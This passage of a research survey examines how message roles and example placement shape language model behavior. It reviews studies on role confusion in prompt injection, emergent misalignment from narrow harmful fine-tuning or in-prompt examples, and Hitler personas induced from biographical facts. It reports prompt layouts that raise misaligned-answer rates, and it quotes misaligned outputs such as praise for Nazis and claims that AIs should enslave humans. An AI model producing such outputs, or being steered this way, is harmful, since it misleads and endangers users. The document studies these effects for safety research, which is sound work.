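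Tool definitions are a confound here. The chat templates write the list of available tools into the system or developer turn, so a policy in the real system message sits next to the list, while the labeled version in a user message comes after it. Format tasks have no tools of their own and show no drop, which is consistent with the tool list causing the drop elsewhere. But the tool list can't fully explain the gpt-oss results, because tasks about the order of steps or about refusing an action also come with tools, and there the developer message won more often than the labeled text, by 19 and 26 points. Running the tool tasks with the definitions moved elsewhere would test the idea directly.

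Message boundaries matter too. When Laddha and colleagues put two conflicting lines in one user message, the output followed the first line 72% to 95% of the time, compared with 23% to 63% when they split the lines into two messages.

This complicates another comparison of roles, by Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. They measured how often the models followed the system message's requirement over the user's, then subtracted how often the models followed the same requirement when it came first in a single user message containing both. A positive difference means that the system role made the models more likely to follow the requirement.

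| Model | Effect of the system role, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +2 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15 |
| Two Llama models | −26 and −29 |

Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the models at the bottom as anti-hierarchy. But their control puts both requirements in one message, where coming first is a large advantage, while the system-user version splits them between two messages. The negative values may therefore reflect the loss of that advantage more than any discounting of the system role. Comparing the system message with an earlier, separate user message would settle this. The same reasoning makes the positive value for gpt-oss-20b more convincing. Laddha and colleagues found that the first of two lines lost 20 points on that model when the lines were split, so the system role probably had to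 offset a similar loss before it showed any gain. The value for Gemma-3-27B is near zero because its template merges the system message into the user's turn.

### How models represent their own messages

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for the effect of the label inside the network. They put the same short, neutral description in an assistant, user or system message and kept the rest of the conversation the same. They then measured the distance $D$ between the model's internal states for each pair of roles, and for the assistant role computed

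$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{\tfrac{1}{2}(D_{AU} + D_{AS})}.$$

A small $R_A$ means that the user and system versions are close together and the assistant version is far from both. If the first two are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 8 units from each, $R_A$ is 2/8, or 0.25. The corresponding ratio for the user role is 8/5, or 1.6. Li and colleagues count a layer as marking the assistant's messages if the assistant's ratio is lower than both of the others for at least 80% of the test texts.

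Thirteen of 25 open models had such a layer beyond the first third of their depth. The mark also affected predictions when nobody asked about the source. Li and colleagues measured how much next-token probabilities shifted between the assistant's version and the others, then divided that by the shift between the user and system versions. The median ratio was 0.46 in models without the mark. Among models with the mark, it was 5.1 in those that could also identify their own messages and 1.3 in those that could not.

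To test identification, the researchers asked each model who wrote the message. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 when the message had the assistant label and at most 0.07 otherwise. Seven models could distinguish messages labeled as their own, and all seven were among the 13 with the mark. The researchers had written all the texts, so the models were using the label, not recognizing their own writing. Authorship can also matter. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate an output more favorably when it appears in their own turn, but this effect is much smaller when another model or a person wrote the output.

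Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six models. At each layer, they found the eight directions in which the assistant and user versions differed most. They replaced the assistant version's values along these directions with the user version's and changed nothing else. Afterward, the models answered "you" at most 7% of the time. The opposite edit made models claim user messages as their own, though in some models only slightly. Neither edit hurt accuracy on unrelated questions, such as what the last number in the message was. Li and colleagues also tested the edits in a guessing game with no questions about authorship. In the game, a message states that its writer has chosen a secret number, and the model has to work out from the role label whether to guess or to wait for a guess. In the four models that passed a check showing they could play the game, the edits moved behavior in the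 predicted direction.

Other representations depend on whose turn the model is processing. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that when a user and an assistant take turns describing people, a model keeps what the current speaker said earlier separate from what the other speaker said. The same part of the representation holds the assistant's earlier descriptions during assistant turns and the user's during user turns, so the user's descriptions have no fixed place.

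The role can also change how a model represents the content of a statement. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that, in a scripted argument about whether language models are conscious, the model's internal representation of which answers were factual switched back and forth with the side it was playing. The paper interprets this as role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge.

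Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, studied models that play the user to test other systems. They found a direction in the model's internal states that separates the user's perspective on a dialogue from the assistant's. Pushing the states along this direction made the simulated users more realistic, but could also exaggerate their behavior and override their individual profiles.

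A model can have a clear internal signal and still not obey the system message. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system in only 10% of the conflicts set by Balp-Straffon and colleagues. A linear classifier reading the model's internal states just before it answered could predict which side the model would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the requirements and the style of the prompt. On four of the conflicts, the researchers shifted the internal states along a direction built from such classifiers, and the share of coherent answers that followed the system rose from 13% to 53%.

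### Markers, position and style

In a correctly formatted chat, the role name after the latest opening marker is enough to identify the speaker. Ordinary training conversations also contain other cues that nearly always agree with the role name. For example, system messages come first, and user messages usually contain requests. A model can learn these cues instead of the role name and make few mistakes until the cues and the role name disagree.

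*The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models trained to keep trusted system instructions apart from untrusted user text used such shortcuts, relying partly on the type of task and partly on how close a text was to the beginning of the input. Changing the tokens' position numbers to make the two roles easier to tell apart improved the separation substantially. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) and *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) both report that models also identify the speaker partly by a text's style and content, not only by its label.

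Li and colleagues ruled out style and content as the source of their mark by using the same text in every role. They also tested position and markers separately in Qwen3.8-27B. Matching token positions across roles lowered the probability of "you" only from 0.795 to 0.791. Removing one marker, the empty reasoning block that the template adds to the assistant's earlier messages, lowered it from 0.79 to 0.10 when the model answered directly. When the model reasoned first, it still answered "you" 63% of the time without the block. In gpt-oss-120b, hiding the two extra tokens that the template adds to assistant messages lowered the rate only from 97% to 94%.

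A model can therefore treat a worked example in an assistant turn more or less strongly as its own answer, depending on whether the software keeps an empty block that most programmers never see.

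## Where worked examples sit in the prompt

The experiments above moved a single claim or instruction between roles. Worked examples can be moved in the same way, and with some models their position in the prompt determines whether they help or hurt. This affects any comparison with fine-tuning, because the score for prompting usually comes from only one layout.

### Four layouts for the same three examples

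Suppose a model has to label film reviews as positive or negative. The three examples are "Dull from start to finish" (negative), "A joy to watch" (positive) and "I left halfway through" (negative). The new review is "I would see it again".

| Layout | System message | Earlier turns | Final user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the system prompt | Instruction and three labeled reviews | None | New review |
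| Start of the user message | Instruction | None | Three labeled reviews, then the new review |
| End of the user message | Instruction | None | New review, then the three labeled reviews |
| As conversation turns | Instruction | Three user messages with one review each, every one followed by an assistant message with its label | New review |

The first three layouts present the labels as quoted text, and the fourth presents them as the model's own earlier answers. A model may continue what looks like its own past behavior more readily than it imitates quoted examples. Some open models internally mark assistant messages as their own, which makes this hypothesis plausible but doesn't show that the mark affects learning from examples.

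A simpler explanation predicts the same result. The model always answers right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. When the examples are turns, their labels follow the same marker, so the model can look up what came after it earlier. In the other layouts, the labels follow ordinary words such as "Label:", and the model has to apply the pattern in a new place. Editing the internal mark, as Li, Li and colleagues did for questions of authorship, could separate the two explanations, because it changes whose message the model takes the label to be without changing any tokens.

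### Before or after the question

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, compared the first three layouts, testing the start and the end of the system prompt separately. They gave five examples to ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on eight tasks. The table shows their published scores, averaged over the ten models. The first four rows show the percentage of correct answers. The scores for the two summary tasks are ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary on a scale from 0 to 100.

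| Task | System prompt, start | System prompt, end | User message, start | User message, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, news topics | 80.4 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
| ARC, school science | 79.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 74.0 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 68.9 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD, questions on a passage | 62.7 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 46.7 |
| XSum, very short summaries | 19.8 | 21.9 | 22.7 | 14.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail, news summaries | 24.7 | 24.4 | 24.5 | 17.6 |

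Cobbina and Zhou's averages support placing examples before the question, but not their stronger conclusion that examples work best at the start of the prompt. On MMLU, the three positions before the question did not differ significantly, and on XSum the start of the system prompt was the worst of the three.

The cleanest test of the message role's effect is to compare examples at the end of the system prompt with examples at the start of the user message. The instruction, examples and question come in the same order in both, so only the message boundary moves. The averages for these two positions differ by at most 1.3 points on any task in the table. Some individual models' scores differed more, such as Mixtral 8×7B's, which fell from 80% to 74% on ARC when the examples were in the user message.

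The role can matter more for rules than it did for these examples. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports moving a block of 160 rules for an essay from the system prompt to the user message. Compliance rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for a Qwen model, fell by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for another Qwen model, and showed no clear change for Claude Sonnet 5. An average across these models would be close to zero, hiding these differences.

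Placing the examples after the question hurt performance much more. The prompt then ends with a worked answer to a different question. On MMLU, Cohere's 8-billion-parameter model fell from 93% to 5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model was probably answering the wrong question or using the wrong format. Cobbina and Zhou suggest two other causes but tested neither. Earlier tokens may have more influence in models that process text from left to right, and examples may appear in fixed positions in the training data.

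In some cases, though, the examples worked best at the end of the prompt. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Llama 3 70B scored 42 with the examples at the end and between 6 and 12 with them elsewhere. That score measures word overlap with the reference answer, so it may partly reflect how the model wrote its solutions. The end position was also best for the largest Qwen and Llama models on summaries of book chapters, with prompts of about 23,000 tokens.

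### Gains over no examples, flipped answers and model size

Without examples, the ten models averaged 33.6% on MMLU. Five examples before the question raised the average to about 69%, while five after the question raised it only to 45.2%, which was not a significant gain. The baseline is suspiciously low for a group that includes models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. The system prompt asked for the answer as a JSON object, so part of the gain may come from the examples showing the models how to format an answer.

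On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, every model scored between 29% and 36% wherever the examples sat in the prompt. Guessing among the three labels would give 33%, so these scores can't be used to judge the effect of placement.

Accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change. If ten right answers out of 100 become wrong and ten wrong ones become right, accuracy is the same but 20% of the answers have flipped. On AG News, moving the examples from the start of the user message changed up to 45.5% of Qwen 1.5B's answers, but changed its accuracy by at most 13 points. Reordering the examples can also change a model's answers, so some of these flips may reflect a general sensitivity to any change in the prompt.

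Larger models were usually less sensitive to the position of the examples. The table shows how much MMLU scores drop when the examples move from the start to the end of the user message.

| Model | Examples first, % | Examples last, % | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 50 | 38 | −12 |
| Qwen 7B | 69 | 41 | −28 |
| Qwen 72B | 81 | 82 | +1 |
| Llama 3 3B | 57 | 23 | −34 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58 | 57 | −1 |
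| Llama 3 70B | 81 | 77 | −4 |

The best position also changed with model size. Over the eight tasks, Qwen 1.5B mostly did best with the examples in the system prompt, and Llama 3 70B with the examples at the start of the user message. Cobbina and Zhou think large models may benefit from having the examples close to the question. The evidence is thin, because the large models' scores in the different positions were often only a point or two apart. The SQuAD scores all fall on whole or half points, which is consistent with a test of 200 questions. On a test of that size, a two-point difference is four answers.

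### Examples as conversation turns

Cobbina and Zhou did not test the fourth layout, but Li and Ni (2026) did in *Measured or Real?*, using two solved examples and the 2,365 four-option questions of ARC-Easy. They either wrote the examples in front of the question or gave them as earlier turns, with each example's question from the user and its answer letter from the assistant. They repeated each test with four wordings of the instructions. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the lowest and highest accuracy across the four wordings in brackets.

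| Model | No examples | Examples in front of the question | Examples as turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.2 | 66.9 (36.6–78.2) | 89.5 (89.3–89.5) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.3 | 33.5 (26.8–40.5) | 73.1 (71.9–74.1) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68.4 | 53.6 (46.3–59.2) | 73.2 (72.9–73.6) |
| Falcon3-3B | 86.5 | 87.8 (87.6–88.0) | 88.1 (87.9–88.2) |

For three of the four models, the same two examples lowered accuracy in one layout and raised it in the other. Giving the examples as turns also made the wording of the instructions almost irrelevant. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy varied by about 42 points across wordings when the examples came before the question, and by 0.2 points when they were given as turns.

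The layout also changed which model scored higher. Falcon3-3B led Llama-3.2-3B by 21 points when the examples came before the question, but trailed it by 1.4 when they were given as turns. In their larger comparison of 15 models, Li and Ni found 16 cases on four benchmarks in which putting two examples before the question reversed which of two models led. Llama-3.2-3B was one of the two models in 15 of those cases. Its drop on ARC-Easy disappears when the examples are given as turns, so at least some of these reversals probably come from the layout rather than a poor ability to learn from examples.

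The scoring method may have enlarged the effect. Li and Ni considered only the first token of the answer and took the option letter with the highest probability. A model that would have written a sentence before giving its letter could score badly even if that letter was correct, and examples written as turns show the model that its reply should start with the letter. The effect may also depend on the pair of examples, which was the same throughout. None of the four models had more than about 3 billion parameters, and the size of the effect in current frontier models is unknown.

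An older test by the software company LangChain, *Few-shot prompting to improve tool-calling performance* (2024), suggests the same thing. Models had to use calculators with altered rules, such as an addition tool that always adds an extra 1.2. The examples were earlier conversations, some of which showed a user correcting the assistant after it ignored a tool's result. Claude 3 Haiku got 11% right without examples and 75% with three examples as messages. When LangChain pasted the examples into the system prompt as one string, the Claude 3 models improved little or not at all. OpenAI's models gained less from examples in general.

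This comparison changed several things at once. The string was in the system role and used a markup that LangChain suspects was a poor choice for Claude. Messages can also carry tool calls in the form the model has to produce. The result shows that the way examples were presented made a large difference to these models, but not which of these changes was responsible.

Writing speaker names as ordinary text is a much weaker change. In *Factors affecting the in-context learning abilities of LLMs for dialogue state tracking*, Hegde, Kesiraju and colleagues (2025) asked three small models to extract details such as a taxi's destination from a dialogue. Removing the words "User:" and "Agent:" from the dialogues in the prompt changed the share of correct details the models found by about 1 to 2 points. These names identify the speakers in a quoted conversation but don't turn an example into one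 of the model's own messages.

### The defaults of testing software

According to its *Chat Templates* guide, lm-evaluation-harness now uses turns by default whenever the chat template is on. EleutherAI first added chat templates in version 0.4.3, with a separate switch for turns, so scores from different versions may come from different layouts.

Other developers had already put worked examples in turns for some tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, describes using this layout, which it calls "Multiturn ICL", for several benchmarks, including one with 15 question-and-answer pairs. It also reports that models often failed to follow the required answer format even with examples in turns, so the developers had to extract answers in several different ways.

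The chat template can matter even when the prompt has no examples. Hugging Face's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) compared seven open models with and without their templates on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Zephyr-7b-beta scored 39 points higher with its template. These models are old, and the comparison measures the effect of a familiar format rather than the placement of examples.

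Earlier turns are also rare in the prompts that Basmov and colleagues collected from code. A benchmark score measured when the examples are placed in earlier turns may therefore overstate how much the same examples would help in an ordinary prompt.

### What this means for comparisons with fine-tuning

Whether a fine-tuned model looks better or worse than a prompted one can depend on the prompt's layout. Suppose fine-tuning brought Llama-3.2-3B to 80% on ARC-Easy. It would beat prompting by 13 points if the two examples were placed in front of the question, but lose by more than 9 points if they were written as conversation turns. Both measurements would be accurate, but neither would show how fine-tuning compares with prompting in general.

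Small gaps between prompting and fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence. Another layout might have reversed prompting's two-point lead with 30 examples in the tests by Bornschein and colleagues. The failure of fine-tuned models on reversed facts is stronger evidence, because a different layout could close that gap only by ruining the prompted score completely.

For a model fine-tuned on chat data, the closest match is a prompt that presents the examples as turns. Matching the format doesn't even out the tuning, so researchers who try several learning rates for fine-tuning should also try several prompt layouts, choosing among them on questions outside the test set. They could also report the full range of scores across layouts. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this for prompt wording in *CLEVA*, which tested 23 Chinese language models. They wrote about four templates per test set and reported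 the lowest and highest scores along with the spread.

None of the layout experiments described here included a model fine-tuned on the same examples, so it is unknown whether placing examples in separate turns makes a prompted model behave more like a fine-tuned one or only raises its score. This matters for the experiments on biographical facts, because one replication puts its questions and answers inside a single user turn.

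## Narrow bad advice that changes unrelated answers

The worked examples in the previous section showed a model how to do the task it was then tested on, but examples can also change a model's answers on other subjects. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after a model receives narrow harmful examples. Researchers first produced it by fine-tuning, and it did not appear when they put the same kind of examples in a prompt, which suggested that fine-tuning and prompting differ fundamentally. Later experiments did produce it with prompts, but they used different examples, and it appeared only in some models and prompt layouts.

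### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for simple Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw the assistant didn't mention. When asked about unrelated matters, the trained model sometimes expressed admiration for Nazis, gave dangerous advice or wrote that AIs should enslave humans. The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team selected and 6% on 48 that the team had registered in advance.

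Evans describes the controls in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the same work. Training on secure code caused no misalignment, and neither did training in which the user asked for insecure code and gave a reason. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model trained to accept them. However, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on the insecure code requested with a reason does give misaligned answers when the test prompt resembles the training prompts.

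Evans suggests this happens because making the assistant slightly more malicious lowers the training loss, since a malicious assistant is more likely than a well-behaved one to write such code. Malice limited to code would also lower the loss, but no training example penalizes malice elsewhere.

Role labels also affect how often models give misaligned answers. Base models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 58.2% of the time when the chat template named the speakers "User" and "Assistant", but 5.6% of the time when it named them "User_1" and "User_2". After training on secure code, the figures were 2.6% and 1.6%.

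Betley and colleagues could not reproduce the effect with examples in a prompt. They tried up to 256 examples with GPT-4o, according to *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026). That is about 4% of the training set, and the difference matters because the fine-tuned effect grows with the size of the dataset.

### Bad advice in the prompt

Afonin and colleagues tested 11 models from the Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen families. Three of their example datasets, which Turner and colleagues had generated with GPT-4o in 2025, covered medicine, personal finance and extreme sports. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which uses the same three datasets, describes them as innocuous requests with subtly harmful answers. In one example, a parent asks about saving for a child's education and the assistant recommends cryptocurrency. A fourth dataset contained common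 misconceptions, such as the belief that red capes anger bulls, and the researchers removed any that could do direct harm.

Each prompt was a single user message. It contained 16 examples, with "Prompt" and "Response" as plain-text headings, then the test question and an empty "Response" for the model to fill in. The test questions were the 48 that Betley and colleagues had registered, excluding any about the subject of the advice.

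GPT-4o, the judge, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and separately for coherence. Afonin and colleagues discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. Two of them also rated 136 answers by hand. One found 26 misaligned answers, of which the judge missed 9, and the other found 27, of which it missed 11. The judge wrongly flagged at most one answer, so the published rates are probably too low.

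Without examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers. With 16 examples of bad advice, the rate ranged from zero for two Qwen models to 21.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. The misconceptions produced the highest overall rate, 24.2%, also in Gemini 3 Pro. Two of them were enough to produce a rate above zero.

The result for misconceptions is harder to interpret than the result for bad advice, because a model that merely keeps giving false answers will give a dangerous one when asked about scuba diving, and no subject could be excluded to prevent this. The examples also had to be consistently false. When half were true, Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from 24.2% to 1.6%.

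Larger models had clearly higher rates of misaligned answers in five of nine comparisons, tied in three and had a lower rate in one. However, the comparisons involve only five pairs of models, and the exact sizes of the Gemini and Grok models are unknown. Reasoning before answering did not lower the rate. Gemini 3 Flash gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time with reasoning and 12.8% without, a difference within the margin of error.

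### One added instruction

In a sample of 264 reasoning texts behind misaligned answers, 67% mentioned harm, danger or recklessness, and many went on to state that the answer should match the examples. Afonin and colleagues concluded that two learned aims, giving safe answers and following the context, were in conflict. If so, telling the model which aim comes first should change the rate of misaligned answers. They added one short instruction at the start of the prompt to prioritize either safety or following the context. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers when the prompt contained 16 misconceptions.

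| Model | No instruction | Safety first | Context first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2 | 1.2 | 41.2 |
| Grok 4 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4 | 0.0 | 15.1 |

The prediction held for three of the models. Grok 4's rate fell with the safety instruction but didn't rise with the other one. The test can't show that a conflict existed before the instruction was added, because a model that follows instructions would probably shift in these directions anyway.

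### From no effect to a clear one

Three things changed between the failed attempt and the successful one: the subject of the examples, the models, and the layout with plain headings.

To isolate the effect of the examples' subject, Afonin and colleagues put 64 insecure-code examples into their own layout and tested two Gemini and two Qwen models. None of the models gave a misaligned answer, while examples of bad advice produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 17% in the same test. They suspect the difference arises because the insecure-code examples are code and the questions call for prose. Qwen3 Max, for instance, answered a request for help with a hangover by writing a web program.

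Fine-tuning experiments support this suspicion. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Changing the format lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average, and they conclude that advice is the more effective format for causing misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, and every set misaligned it more than insecure code did. They attribute the gap partly to how they generated the data and partly to the model's tendency to answer in code, which their grader does not count as misaligned. The choice of insecure code therefore made a null result more likely when the examples were in the prompt.

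The effect also varies by model. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave several newer models eight examples of risky financial advice in the same layout. The rate was 40.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.9% for Grok 4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. Each zero comes from only 32 answers, too few to rule out a rate of several percent. Neither team tested GPT-4o with bad advice in its prompt, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o would resist any examples or only insecure code.

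Liu and colleagues studied the layout most closely. They put the same eight harmful financial answers in a single user message to Gemini 3.1 Pro and varied only how the message presented them. They used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, with nearly the same thresholds.

| Presentation of the harmful answers | Misaligned answers, % |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, with the last answer left open | 37.5 |
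| Questions and answers, labeled as negative examples | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers, labeled as case reports | 0.8 |
| Documents to consult | 0.0 |
| Documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0 |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9 |
| Log of an assistant's answers, with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3 |

The difference between open examples and documents persisted in a larger test with ten sets of examples. The rates were 30.6% with open examples and 0.6% with documents for finance, and 32.3% and 0.8% for sports. Harmless documents with an instruction to imitate them gave a rate of zero. The effect therefore requires both harmful content and a cue to continue it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge, though, that when the cue is an explicit instruction, the model may simply be obeying it.

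### Real assistant turns

Liu and colleagues tested examples in real assistant messages, which Afonin and colleagues didn't do. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers for financial and sports advice.

| Model and role of the harmful answers | No instruction to continue | Instruction to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, assistant messages | 4.8 and 1.0 | 52.4 and 45.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tool messages | 0.0 and 1.0 | 44.8 and 45.7 |
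| Grok 4.1, assistant messages | 0.0 and 0.0 | 35.2 and 19.0 |
| Grok 4.1, tool messages | 0.0 and 0.0 | 1.0 and 1.9 |

On the same questions, Gemini gave misaligned answers 53% to 68% of the time when the examples were text in a user message with an open slot at the end, even without an instruction to imitate them. Harmful answers were therefore far less effective at causing misalignment under the assistant label than as text under plain headings. The multiple-choice questions in the previous section had the opposite result, since small models learned more from examples given as turns.

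One possible reason is that an open slot makes completing the pattern the whole task, whereas a new user message after real turns is an ordinary request, which the model has been trained to answer safely. No experiment has tested this explanation. The role label did matter for Grok, which followed the instruction to continue when the harmful answers were labeled as its own but almost never when they were labeled as a tool's.

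Real assistant turns also match the fine-tuning format most closely, but without an added instruction, in-context examples placed in those turns have almost no effect. Matching the format therefore widens the gap between prompting and fine-tuning in this case.

### Fine-tuning on bad advice

Fine-tuning can also cause misaligned answers in models that barely respond to examples in a prompt. Nadaf reports that 27.7% of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's answers were misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the same model gave no misaligned answers with eight examples in its prompt, and the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave none even with 128. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports misalignment rates above 40% for OLMo 3 7B after fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education.

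These figures don't show the exact size of the gap, because the fine-tuned models saw far more examples and the studies used different questions and judges. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) warns that such choices can shift a reported rate substantially. Still, a longer prompt may not close the gap. With financial examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was about 40% for two to eight examples but fell to 7.8% for 64, as refusals became more common. This result came from a single set of examples, and Afonin and colleagues found that the rate for misconceptions rose with more examples, up to 32.

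Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, showed that a model can learn to give bad advice on one subject only, but they had to add a KL divergence term to the loss, which penalizes departures from the original model's behavior. The general solution that ordinary training finds reached a lower loss than this narrow one, held up better when perturbed, and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. These differences help explain why ordinary training on bad financial advice also changes answers on other subjects.

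In a separate search with a similar result, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules but found no strong run that fit the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned on unrelated questions.

This account applies only partly to prompts. Prompting doesn't lower a training loss, so the first advantage can't explain why in-context examples change answers on other subjects. The influence on pretraining text might explain this, because it concerns something the model has before fine-tuning.

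### Whether the two effects are the same

A few words can nearly remove the in-context effect, but this doesn't show that it is shallower than the fine-tuned effect, which context can also switch on and off. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25.0% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. A better test would give fine-tuned models the same instruction to prioritize safety, which none of these studies did.

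Li and colleagues argue that the effects differ. They measured how far each test question was from the insecure-code training data in the original model's internal representations. In four fine-tuned models, questions farther from the data drew less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.745. When they instead put eight malicious answers in the prompt, the average correlation was +0.429. This comparison is seriously confounded because the eight answers were not insecure code, so even an effect that weakened with distance from those answers would not necessarily weaken with distance from the code. The four correlations for prompting also varied widely, from about zero to +0.77.

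The same study found large differences among fine-tuned models. Soligo and colleagues had reported that models fine-tuned on different data share one internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues found this direction in a model trained on insecure code, then removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The medical model's misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing its own direction lowered misalignment to 1.3%. If models fine-tuned on code and on advice can differ this much, a difference between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one may not result from the choice between prompting and fine-tuning.

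Nadaf's experiments suggest that in-context examples and fine-tuning may act through some of the same directions in a model's internal states. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and recorded the directions in which its internal states differed. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, though the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%. Directions that a prompt can activate are therefore involved in the misalignment that fine-tuning causes, at least in this model. Nobody has yet shown that examples of bad advice in a prompt act through them.

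The evidence best fits the view that in-context examples set a pattern for the model to follow, while fine-tuning changes how it answers when no pattern is present. Both may still draw on the same representation of a reckless or malicious speaker, as may also happen when the examples are facts about a person's life. Comparing overall rates of harmful behavior won't settle whether they do, because models with similar rates can misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues scored eight kinds of harmful behavior separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and found that fine-tuned models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. They did not score models with harmful examples in the prompt this way.

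## Biographical facts that imply a character

The bad advice in the previous section was harmful in itself, but biographical facts can change a model's answers even when each fact is harmless, because together they identify a person. After enough of them, a model may answer as that person, even on subjects the facts don't cover. The character a model speaks as, with its apparent beliefs and values, is its persona. Both fine-tuning and prompting can change the persona, and one theory treats them as two ways of changing the same quantity. But personas that come from facts in a prompt look more like role-play than those that come from fine-tuning, and some sets of examples that work in training have no effect in a prompt.

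### Harmless facts in training

Betley and colleagues, who had earlier discovered emergent misalignment, described this effect in December 2025 and named it weird generalization. They fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his favorite music and daily habits. No single answer reveals who is speaking. For example, the answer to "Where were you born?" is "I was born in Austria near the German border." The trained model took on Hitler's identity, and its answers about ethics and everyday life also changed, sometimes in harmful ways. In another experiment, a model trained on archaic bird names began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century, when the United States had 38 states.

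*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains such results by treating each training example as evidence about who the assistant is. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speakers. Most people who used archaic bird names lived long ago, so training on those names makes the model more likely to imitate a speaker from that period, including in what it says about other subjects.

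Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, repeated the Hitler experiment by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 90 of the facts. The model identified as Hitler in 71% of its answers to biographical questions after two epochs and in 99% after five.

### The same facts in a prompt

Berczi and colleagues then put the facts in the prompts of models they had not fine-tuned. They asked five questions about identity, such as the speaker's name and year of birth, and five unrelated ones, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question in a separate conversation, after the same facts, and sampled 20 answers to it. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the other answers from 0 to 100 for alignment.

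Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler in half of its answers after about six facts, and in nearly all of them after 15. Its alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53, although none of the facts concern ethics or politics. The same post also gives a score of 20 to 30 with 32 facts, without explaining the difference. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell only from about 91 to 74, because many of those questions had little to do with Hitler's views. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler at most about 90% of the time, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

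A change in the model's answers about ruling the world is better evidence that the persona has spread than the identity score is. A model that has inferred whom the facts describe can give the right year of birth just by continuing the pattern.

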